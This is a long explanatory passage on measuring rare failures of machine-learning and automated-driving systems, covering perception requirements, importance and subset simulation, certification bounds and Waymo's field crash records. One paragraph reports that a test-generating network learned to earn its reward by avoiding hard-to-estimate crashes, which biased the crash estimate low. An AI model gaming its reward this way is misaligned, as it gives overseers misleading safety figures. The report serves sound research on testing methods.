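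Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign aren't independent, and says that developers may use the formula to set the requirement but not to verify that the system meets it. The paper argues that the requirement is still valid because random errors lie between perfect performance and the worst case. This argument is weak, because a network can satisfy the 10% requirement and still make the system exceed its limit. Suppose 1% of signs are faded, and the network misses them in 90% of images but misses other signs in only 9%. Its average miss rate per image is 9.8%, which meets the requirement. But the system would fail to confirm almost every faded sign, so it would miss at least 1 sign in 100, about 50 times the limit.

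The remedy is to test whole approaches. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss. Using a bound that holds for any distribution, Pai also calculates that estimating the miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points takes 26,393 independent images.

Whether a missed sign causes harm also depends on the rest of the system. Engineers often represent the path from error to harm as a fault tree, a diagram they use to calculate the probability of a system failure from the probabilities of its causes. In the tree for Dong and colleagues' underwater vehicle, misclassifying an object can bring the vehicle too close to equipment such as a pipeline. Pai's tree includes faults in the warning display and other hardware as well as the network's errors.

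### Do the numbers need a qualitative argument?

Every method described so far needs the distribution of inputs in real use. Burton argues that nobody can describe this distribution perfectly for a system such as an automated car, so any measured failure rate is only an approximation. The common simplification of counting every test input equally makes the approximation worse.

Burton and Herd (2023) distinguish four levels of uncertainty in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. The lowest is randomness in the world, and the next is the statistical uncertainty that a confidence interval expresses. The top two are doubts about whether the evidence is complete and whether anyone understands the structure of the problem. More test runs narrow the confidence interval but don't show whether the tests included the right situations. Burton and Herd conclude that a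 safety case must combine measured rates with qualitative arguments, for example about why the data represent the intended environment.

For example, the developers of a network that recognises pedestrians may have an incomplete idea of what a pedestrian can look like, and no failure rate measured on their images would reveal the gap. One suggested remedy is to change the requirement so that the car must detect every obstacle, human or not. The developers then need to know less about people's appearance.

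If a team assigns a share δ of real use to the wrong situations, the true failure rate can differ from its estimate by up to δ. For the Tokyo camera, misassigning 0.1% of approaches could mean a true rate of 0.118% instead of the estimated 0.018%. Burton's argument is therefore strongest where the required rate is very low. It matters much less for Pai's requirement of 10% per image, because the same mistake could shift the result by only 0.1 percentage points.

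Qualitative arguments have weaknesses too. Two assessors can read the same one and disagree, and a developer can use one to explain away a bad result. Kläs and colleagues give data errors as an example of a problem that qualitative arguments can't settle. In most real projects, they say, making these errors negligible would cost far more than anyone considers reasonable, yet developers often argue that their data is as good as is reasonably practicable, as if the remaining errors were negligible. Kläs and colleagues therefore included the rate of wrong labels in their calculation, which reduced the allowed failure rate from 0.25% to 0.15%.

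Burton and Herd are right that the numbers aren't enough on their own, but a qualitative argument is most useful when it changes the calculation or the system. For example, knowing how long snow stays on lamps can change the camera's estimated failure rate by a factor of three. If nobody can establish this, the team can report the range from 0.011% to 0.035%, or keep the cars off the road until the lamps are clear.

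## How can simulation estimate failures too rare to observe by plain testing?

Calculating a combined figure requires a failure rate for each situation, but a good system may fail too rarely for road tests to measure those rates. In simulation, a team can run dangerous situations cheaply and without hurting anyone. But if the simulator presents situations as often as they occur in real use, nearly every run is uneventful, and the team needs about as many runs as it would need road trips.

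### What plain random simulation costs

The simplest approach, called plain Monte Carlo, draws *n* scenarios at random from the operational profile, runs the system in each and divides the number of failures by *n*. If the true failure probability is *p*, the result has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). When *p* is small, the relative error *d* (the standard error as a share of *p*) is about 1 ÷ √(np), which gives:

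n ≈ 1 ÷ (p × d²)

To estimate the failure rate by plain testing with a relative error of 10%, the team needs to see about 100 failures, however rare they are. If the system fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs. A detailed simulator can take a minute per run, and at that speed one processor would need about 190 years.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the test and then corrects for the change. Let f(x) be the natural probability of scenario *x* and g(x) its probability in the test. Each failure gets the weight w(x) = f(x) ÷ g(x), and the estimate is:

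P(failure) ≈ (1 ÷ n) × Σ w(x), with the sum over the runs that failed

Suppose a car meets black ice on 1 trip in 100,000 and fails on 10% of those trips, so ice causes one failure per million trips. A team simulates 1,000 trips and puts ice in half of them. About 50 of the 500 icy trips end in failure. Ice is 50,000 times as common in the test as in reality, so each failure has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. Its relative error is about 14%. Plain simulation would need around 50 million runs to match that.

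The best possible test distribution contains only scenarios that end in failure, in their natural proportions. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) proves that a single run from this distribution gives the exact answer, because every weight equals the failure probability. Building the distribution requires already knowing which scenarios fail and their total probability, so practical methods can only approximate it. A poorly chosen distribution can give a larger error than plain simulation.

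### When the test distribution misses a cause

Now suppose the car has a weakness the team overlooked. Low sun occurs on 1 trip in 10,000 and makes the car fail 5% of the time, which adds five failures per million trips. The true rate is six per million, but the team's estimate will almost certainly stay near one per million.

The other 500 simulated trips follow natural conditions, and there is only about a 5% chance that any of them has low sun. The chance that one fails because of low sun is 0.25%. If one does, the failure has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to roughly 1 in 500, more than 300 times too high. Over many repetitions of the whole test, the estimates average six in a million, so the method is statistically unbiased. But a team that runs the test once will probably report one in a million with an error of 14%, and will see no sign of a problem in its data.

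This is under-coverage, which means the test distribution gives too little probability to scenarios that cause a large share of the failures. If the team knew that low sun also caused failures, it could give a third of the runs to ice, a third to low sun and a third to natural conditions. It would then see about 33 failures on ice, each weighted by 0.00003, and 17 in low sun, each weighted by 0.0003, for an estimated failure rate of six in a million.

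Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that an underestimate can stay hidden even in a very simple case. Suppose a car fails if a normally distributed disturbance exceeds 5 standard deviations to the right or 4.5 to the left. The probabilities are 0.29 in a million for the right and 3.4 in a million for the left. A tester who knows only about failures on the right centres the test distribution at 5. A disturbance of 4.5 or more to the left then occurs about once in 10²¹ runs, so the estimate settles at 0.29 in a million, nearly 13 times too low. The spread of the results doesn't reveal the error, because it reflects only the failures on the right.

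### The cross-entropy method

If nobody knows where the failures are, a computer can adapt the test distribution as results come in. The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre and width, and looks for the member closest to the ideal one. (Cross-entropy is the measure of mismatch that it minimises.)

For example, a team may want to know how often a self-driving car hits a car that brakes in front of it. It simulates 1,000 natural scenarios and keeps the 100 in which the gap between the cars became smallest. If the lead car usually brakes at 2 m/s² but averaged 4 m/s² in those 100, the team centres the lead car's braking in the next batch on 4 m/s². It weights the new results, keeps the most dangerous ones again and refits the curve. Once a good share of the runs end in a collision, the team stops adapting the curve and estimates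 the collision rate from a fresh batch.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the family of distributions can represent all the important causes of failure. A single bell curve, for example, can't be centred on both ice and low sun. Arief and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional problem with two separate groups of likely failures. The method found only one group when it used a single bell curve, and it estimated about half the true probability while reporting a relative error below 5% in most cases. It did well with two bell curves, but a team testing a real car doesn't know how many it needs.

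Their own remedy is to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of estimating it directly. They assume that if a scenario causes a failure, any scenario that is more extreme in every respect does too. It follows that any scenario milder in every respect than one the car has survived is safe, and the method treats all other scenarios as possible failures. A neural network simplifies the boundary of this region of possible failures without excluding any of them, and the test distribution covers the most likely point in each part of the region.

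Arief and colleagues also tried the methods on a simulated car following another car whose acceleration changed at random every four seconds for a minute. Plain simulation produced no crash in 10,000 runs. Estimating the upper limit with a relative error of 1% took about 1,000 runs, and they estimate that plain simulation would have taken 3.7 months. Their assumption is plausible for braking, but it fails for glare, which is worst at particular angles of the sun.

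### Subset simulation

Subset simulation splits a rare failure into a series of events that are each fairly common. If F₁ is a mildly dangerous outcome, F₂ a more dangerous one that can happen only within F₁, and so on up to the failure itself, then:

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(failure | last stage)

Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

For the braking example, the team again simulates natural scenarios and ranks them by their smallest gap. The most dangerous tenth have gaps below, say, 8 metres, and this threshold defines F₁. The computer then makes small random changes to the scenarios in that tenth. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that preserves the scenarios' natural proportions, and always rejects a change that brings the gap back above 8 metres. This produces a new batch of scenarios that all belong to F₁. The most dangerous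 tenth of that batch defines F₂, perhaps at 5 metres, and the process continues until the threshold reaches zero.

If all runs were independent, getting the relative error down to 10% would take 5,400 runs per stage, or about 32,000 in total instead of 100 million. In practice it takes more runs, because scenarios descended from the same ancestor resemble one another.

Subset simulation needs a score that gets worse gradually as failure approaches. With low sun, the score may not do this. The detector works normally until the sun reaches a certain angle, then misses the car ahead, so a run with the sun slightly higher looks as safe as any other. The early stages discard that run and keep runs on slippery roads. With 1,000 runs in the first stage, there is also a 90% chance that none has low sun. In Arief and colleagues' two-dimensional test, adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative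 of subset simulation, gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low.

Car makers already use these techniques. Song and colleagues discussed papers with practitioners, including one that applied subset simulation to car-following scenarios learned from real traffic. The practitioners said they used similar methods in their own testing, and that the main difficulty was the number of variables in a scenario.

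### Why finding failures does not give a frequency

Most research on simulated testing looks for failures without estimating how often they occur. Song and colleagues reviewed sixteen papers on critical scenarios and describe only one, on subset simulation, as estimating a failure probability. The others use tools such as genetic algorithms, which build new scenarios from the most dangerous earlier ones.

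If a search finds 40 crashes in 1,000 runs, the 4% crash rate describes the search rather than the car, because a better search would find more crashes in the same car. The result can't be reweighted either, because the weight f(x) ÷ g(x) requires the probability with which the test drew each scenario. A search that always moves towards the most dangerous option has no such probability, or at least none that anyone has calculated. A search that stops at the first crash may also give the same result for two cars that both crash when a lorry sheds its load in fog at dusk, even if one of them also crashes whenever a cyclist wobbles.

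*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly et al., 2020) argues that it is trivial to show that failures exist on a city street, so the frequency and relative likelihood of different kinds of failure are more informative. That is right for deciding whether to release a system. A developer looking for something to repair needs the frequency less, and a search usually finds a first failure sooner than a method that estimates frequency. The team can also use search results to choose the test distribution for importance sampling, provided that it then draws new runs from a known distribution.

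### Driving studies from 2020 and 2023

Sinha and colleagues' neural bridge sampling refines subset simulation. At each stage, it multiplies the natural probability of each scenario by exp(−β × *s*), where *s* measures how far the scenario is from failure, instead of applying a hard cut. At β = 0 the scenarios are natural, and safe ones become less common as β rises. The method estimates the ratio between neighbouring stages from scenarios that are common in both, then multiplies the ratios. It also uses gradients to find small changes that would make a scenario more dangerous, and a neural network to reshape the stages so that they overlap more.

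The table shows the typical relative error over ten trials, calculated from the mean-square errors that Sinha and colleagues published. For each problem, every method had the same number of runs, between 50,000 and 100,000.

| Simulated system | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car on a hill | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
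| Rocket landing, first design | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing game, first driver | about 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, second driver | about 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The two racing drivers had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one failed badly more than twice as often as the other. Other researchers had formally proved the toy car's controller correct for a car starting at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed 16 times in a million. Multilevel splitting did worse than plain simulation in the toy car test because the failures lay in a thin, curved region that its random changes kept missing.

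The results were checked against up to 50 million plain simulations in the same simulator. This comparison shows that the method estimates the simulator's failure rate well, at least on these problems, none of which involved a road vehicle. The check was weak for the racing drivers because 2 million runs contain only about 19 failures of the second driver.

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, moved the idea to real traffic patterns and a real car. Their study appeared in *Nature* in March 2023, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a notice from a transport research centre at the University of Michigan. The test car drives among simulated vehicles that behave like those in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting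 in, more often than a human driver would. The weight of a run is a product over its time steps:

w = Π [natural probability of the move made] ÷ [its probability in the test]

If a cut-in has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 at that moment and the test makes it happen half the time, a resulting crash gets a weight of 0.0002, the ratio of the two probabilities. If the test changed the probabilities at every step, each weight would be the product of hundreds of such ratios and the weights would vary enormously, so the method changes probabilities only when a crash is a real possibility.

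A neural network learns when to intervene through trial and reward. Nearly all moments in traffic are uneventful, so the network learned nothing from the ordinary version of this training. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data, which made up 99.3% of all time steps in one experiment. The table shows how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

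| Test | With natural traffic | With trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m on a two-lane motorway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 25 km on a three-lane motorway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a 4 km motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

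These counts leave out the training runs, which used 500 processor cores. But the trained traffic also made tests of a second driving program about 1,000 times faster than tests in natural traffic, with no further training.

For the two-lane motorway, Feng and colleagues compared the result with 234 million runs in natural simulated traffic. Crash rates, crash types and near misses agreed within the precision of the test. That precision is modest because the natural runs contained only about 37 crashes, enough to estimate the crash rate to within roughly 27% at 90% confidence.

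The track results cover less than the speed-up suggests. The test car was a real Lincoln, but it received the positions of the simulated vehicles by radio, so its cameras and lidar did not have to detect them. The estimate therefore covers planning and control but not the perception errors that concern the Tokyo team. The researchers also used a simpler model of human drivers for the track tests, because their detailed model would still have required around 10,000 laps. The crash rate estimated from the 156 laps is for traffic with those simplified drivers, and it cannot be checked by plain testing because that would take 25 million laps.

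The study also found that training could cause under-coverage. The network was rewarded for keeping the spread of the estimate small. When it learned from tests it had designed itself, it could earn that reward by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate, which made the estimated crash rate too low. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed rule that made a dangerous move 1% of the time.

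### Surrogates and guarantees in 2026

Renganathan and Booth reduce the number of runs much further with a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the outcome of a simulation and how uncertain the prediction is. After a few initial runs, the surrogate gives each scenario a probability of failure. The method draws the next runs mostly where natural probability and predicted failure are both high, updates the surrogate and repeats. The final estimate has two parts:

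P(failure) ≈ (surrogate's failure rate) + (weighted average of real result minus predicted result)

The first part uses a huge number of predictions that take little computation, and the second corrects them with simulations that take much more. For a steel shaft under bending and twisting, with five uncertain inputs, the method came close to the true failure probability of 4.7 in a million with fewer than 100 simulations. Plain simulation would need about 21 million to estimate that probability with a 10% error.

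To avoid missing a cause of failure, the method draws a slowly shrinking share of runs from natural conditions. On one test function, the five initial runs missed three of the four failure regions, but the method found all four within 45 runs. Renganathan and Booth prove that it will eventually sample every region. That guarantees little within the first 100 runs, since natural draws would include low sun only once in 10,000. So few runs can suffice because stress in a shaft changes smoothly with load and diameter, so a few points reveal the whole pattern. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that the method scales poorly to many inputs and needs a known input distribution. A camera image has far too many inputs, and a classifier's errors may not follow a smooth pattern.

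Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, address the missing guarantee. One of them works at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, and DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the procedure in three steps:

1. Find: a surrogate chooses tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions until it has mapped the region where failures are likely.
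2. Target: the team draws a share α of the runs from that region and the rest from natural conditions. No weight can then exceed W = 1 ÷ (1 − α), even for a failure outside the mapped region.
3. Certify: the team calculates an upper limit on the failure probability that holds at a stated confidence for the actual number of runs.

With *N* runs, a weighted average of Z, a sample variance of V and a confidence of 1 − β, the limit is:

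Z + √(2V × ln(2 ÷ β) ÷ N) + 7 × W × ln(2 ÷ β) ÷ (3 × (N − 1))

The last term allows for causes that the search missed. In the black-ice test, half of the 1,000 runs followed natural conditions, so W = 2. At 95% confidence, the last term and the certified limit are both 1.7%, although the estimate was one in a million. The limit is this high because 500 natural trips can't rule out a cause as rare as low sun.

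The certificate also requires many runs. With N runs, the last term is at least 8.6 ÷ N at 95% confidence, whatever the value of α. Certifying a rate of one in a million therefore takes more than 8.6 million runs, whereas the rule of three needs 3 million plain runs without a failure. Dietrich and colleagues tested the method at much higher rates. For a simulated drone that failed in about 1.37% of runs, a million runs gave an upper limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. In its present form, the certificate gives tighter limits when failures are uncommon but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed when they are extremely rare.

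### Errors that more runs do not remove

DNV says the guarantee depends on the simulator being realistic enough and on assigning the right probabilities to the operating conditions. If either assumption is wrong, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error. Sinha and colleagues also warn that a gap between simulated and real conditions could lead to overconfidence.

The scenario model supplies f(x), the natural probability in every weight, so an error in the frequency of ice carries over into the estimate, as it did for snow in Tokyo. The estimate can also be wrong if the model misses correlations between conditions. Suppose the car fails on ice only in the dark, and that 30% of all trips but 90% of icy trips are in the dark. A model that treats ice and darkness as independent will underestimate the frequency of these failures by a factor of three.

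A team can measure this error by fitting the model to part of its recorded data and comparing the predicted frequencies with those in the rest. It can also recalculate the estimate under other plausible frequencies without new simulations, because only the weights change. If ice occurs on 3 trips in 100,000 instead of 1, each of the same 50 failures has a weight of 0.00006, and the estimate becomes three in a million. Sinha and colleagues mention a more systematic version, which looks for the highest failure probability among all distributions close to the assumed one. Neither calculation helps with a condition that the simulator leaves out. For example, Feng and colleagues' tests varied road layout and vehicle movements, but not weather.

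The simulator itself can misrepresent physics or sensors. Simulated ice may have too much grip, or simulated glare may look unlike anything a real lens produces. Song and colleagues consulted practitioners, who rated simulator credibility third among twelve open questions, at 4.2 out of 5. The practitioners particularly doubted tests that alter individual pixels, because a real camera may never record the resulting images.

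The team can measure this error directly by repeating a sample of the simulated scenarios on a test track and comparing each pair of outcomes. It can then correct the simulator's estimate in the same way that Renganathan and Booth correct a surrogate's. Suppose the team repeats 100 of the icy trips. Eight fail only on the track and three only in the simulator, so the real failure rate on ice is about 5 percentage points higher than the simulated one. Multiplied by the frequency of ice, this difference raises the estimate from 1 to 1.5 in a million. The standard error of the correction is about 0.33 in a million, since only 11 trips gave different results. The team should choose the trips from the dangerous scenarios that determine the estimate, because a simulator that is accurate on dry roads may still be wrong about ice.

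The simulated behavior of other road users is harder to check, because nobody can ask real drivers to cause near collisions on a track. The standard driver models in SUMO, the traffic simulator that Feng and colleagues used, are designed never to crash, so they built new models from recordings of human drivers. One way to test such a model is to simulate traffic with only human drivers and see whether it reproduces the recorded distances between vehicles, the near misses and the American rate of about 1.9 crashes per million miles. A model that passes still describes only how people drive around one another, and they may drive differently around an automated car.

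Importance sampling makes the estimate especially sensitive to errors in the traffic model, because it relies on the natural probability of moves that drivers rarely make. If a dangerous cut-in happens once in 2,000 opportunities but the model puts it at once in 10,000, every resulting crash gets a fifth of the weight it should. A recording with only four such cut-ins leaves their frequency uncertain by a factor of more than two in either direction. Cutting the simulation's statistical error from 30% to 10% takes nine times as many runs and hardly narrows that range, so recording more traffic would help more.

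## What do records and near misses from real operation show?

Road tests, prior beliefs and simulations are used to predict how a system will behave in service. Once it is in service, its operator can count failures directly, in real situations that occur as often as they naturally do. But this evidence comes late, and small choices about what to count can change the result a lot.

### What a field rate needs

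A field rate is the number of events divided by exposure. It requires a definition of the event that everyone applies in the same way, a complete count, and a known exposure. Judging whether the rate is good also requires a comparison group that faced similar conditions.

Crashes have to be counted the same way for driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, gives the example of two human drivers who each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver crashed after 100 miles. A driverless car company counts every crash involving one of its cars, so the human rate used for comparison must count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022 the American rate was 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower number would make a driverless fleet look more than 70% worse,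 relative to human drivers, than it is.

Records of failures often omit how much the system was used. Driverless car companies in the United States must report crashes but not miles driven. Of these companies, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a notice from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often the other companies' cars crash per mile.

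### Waymo's record up to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. Waymo compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's count and leave out any uncertainty in the human figure.

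| Outcome | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. The results for injury crashes in each area show how much depends on the human side of the comparison:

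| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |

Waymo's rate varies by a factor of 1.7 between areas, and the human rate by a factor of 3.4. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers, so the overall figure of 82% depends heavily on the estimate for that city.

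### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo calculates the figures for human drivers from police records and traffic data in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts. The traffic data are annual averages, so they don't distinguish day from night.

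In a separate analysis of the first 127 million miles, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo accounted for the day and hour of driving. *Do time of day and day of week matter* combined crash records with hourly traffic volumes. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were two to six times the average. Compared with human drivers matched by place, day and hour, Waymo's cars still had 82% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer serious ones (78% to 100%). But according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), 53% of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when many drivers are tired or drunk. Crash rates for sober, attentive drivers alone aren't available, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

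The most useful independent check is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They read the description of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven very few miles, its rate was slightly higher than the human rate. The result for cyclists was inconclusive because there were only three crashes.

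Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. But the two studies differ widely on the injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco, which Teoh and colleagues put at 1.27 per million miles and Waymo puts at 6.71. Applying Waymo's adjustment for unreported injuries raises the lower figure to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including suburbs, while Waymo weighted its estimate towards the streets its taxis use. In Phoenix, the same adjustment for unreported injuries accounts for the entire difference between the two studies.

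Waymo's injury figures also benefit from empty cars, because a taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines this effect in driverless crashes at several companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes and in 66% of comparable human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how bad crashes are once they occur, not how often they occur. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

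The age of Waymo's cars explains little of its lower rate of bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Together, these studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on city streets in these places. The exact percentage reduction is much less certain. The studies also aren't evidence about driving in snow, which hardly ever falls there, or about other companies' cars.

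### What the miles show about deaths

The 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock called for, but they based that number on the national death rate for all roads.

The IIHS data provide a closer benchmark. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles of that study. Average human drivers would be expected to have about one over that distance and would have a 33% chance of having none, so Waymo's result is weak evidence of a lower rate.

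Average drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't give a separate figure for deaths, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total of about three serious crashes includes any fatal ones, but leaves out crashes for which Waymo couldn't get a police report in time. At 95% confidence, the upper limit for fatal crashes over this distance would be three if none of those crashes was fatal, which is half the human figure, and 7.8 if all three were, which is more than the human figure.

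The benchmark is also uncertain. In a study of 50 urban areas, Waymo found that drivers on ordinary streets in Memphis have 8.4 times as many fatal crashes per mile as those in Boston. An average over several cities can therefore differ greatly from the rate on the streets where a fleet drives.

Indirect evidence from Waymo also makes it plausible that its cars have a lower death rate than human-driven cars. They don't speed, and their software can't be drunk or distracted by a phone. Waymo researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, and the software may cause fatal crashes that a human driver wouldn't.

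### The closed freeway lanes

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and no car hit anything. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

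The problem was already known in June, when Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after at least 13 entries into freeway work zones (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*). Waymo had earlier paused freeway service, and the recall led to a software update (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). A second recall in November covered 4,488 cars and 11 entries into closed lanes, and it had no final fix by 28 November (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

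A closed lane is a triggering condition, and driving into it is a failure. This failure could not show up in the published averages, because they cover only ordinary streets and count only crashes, and none of the cars in the closure crashed. Even if the averages had included the 11 entries, and one in ten had led to an injury crash, that would have added only about one crash to a total of 183.

The average is still useful for deciding whether to keep the taxis on city streets, where they continued to operate. For the freeway decision, the relevant rate is entries per closure encountered. Crash reports don't include the number of entries or of closures encountered. A company that logged both could also test whether its fix worked. If its cars had entered 13 closures before an update, they would need to encounter 3 ÷ 1.3 = 2.3 times as many closures as before, without entering any, to show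 at 95% confidence that the update cut the rate by 90%. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the restriction stays until Waymo shows effective corrective action. A few weeks without an entry would not be enough to show that the fix worked.

### Crashes missing from the records

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving under its Standing General Order. At first, almost any physical contact counted. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 reports described 977 separate incidents, since companies file updates and two companies may report the same crash. After removing events such as being hit by a parking-gate arm, they had 736 crashes, of which they judged 159 serious enough that a person might have called the police. Comparing the raw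 number of reports with police statistics would therefore overcount crashes by a factor of more than ten.

By contrast, NHTSA estimates that about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, based on police data, insurance data and a national telephone survey. Waymo corrects for this in its figure for human injury crashes. Without the correction, the expected number would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. If half of all injury crashes in these cities went unreported, the advantage would be 87%. There is no simple confidence interval for the 32%, and the true share may differ from city to city.

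Researchers can also estimate a missing share by comparing two incomplete lists, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the police recorded *n*₁ injury crashes, hospitals recorded *n*₂ and *m* appear on both lists, then the total is approximately:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

With 600 police records, 400 hospital records and 300 crashes in both, the estimate is 800 crashes, so the police missed a quarter. The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a crash more likely to appear on the other. Serious crashes tend to appear on both, which makes the overlap *m* too large and the estimated total too low.

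Company reports also have gaps. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from their written descriptions and checked the results against the coded fields on the same forms. In 7.5% of injury crashes and 17.9% of crashes with an airbag deployment, the model classified the crash as too minor for the police, and the description left out the injury or the airbag. The company's framing also affected the results. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the company's account. A study that relies on descriptions alone will therefore make driverless cars look better than they are.

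A change in reporting rules can also look like a change in safety. NHTSA's damage threshold for reporting crashes rose on 16 June 2025, so the number of minor crashes reported should drop even if the cars drive as before. Waymo (2025) describes how it adapted its figures. Counts of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments are more reliable for comparisons over time, because companies had to report those crashes both before and after the change.

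### Near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a fleet collects evidence from them much sooner. Engineers often measure how close a near miss came to a crash by time to collision, which is the distance to the other vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 15 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The analyst records the lowest value reached in each encounter.

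The simplest way to forecast crashes is to multiply the number of near misses by a fixed ratio, such as one crash per 1,000 near misses. But the ratio differs between a motorway and a car park, and it can change with every update to the system. Extreme value theory uses more of the data. It estimates how often crashes will happen from how quickly events become rarer as they get closer to a collision.

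The usual version is called peaks over a threshold. The analyst picks a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, keeps only encounters below it, and measures by how much each one went beyond it. Call this excess *y*. An encounter that got down to 1.1 seconds has an excess of 0.4, and a collision, where the time reaches zero, has an excess of 1.5. For a wide range of distributions, excesses beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

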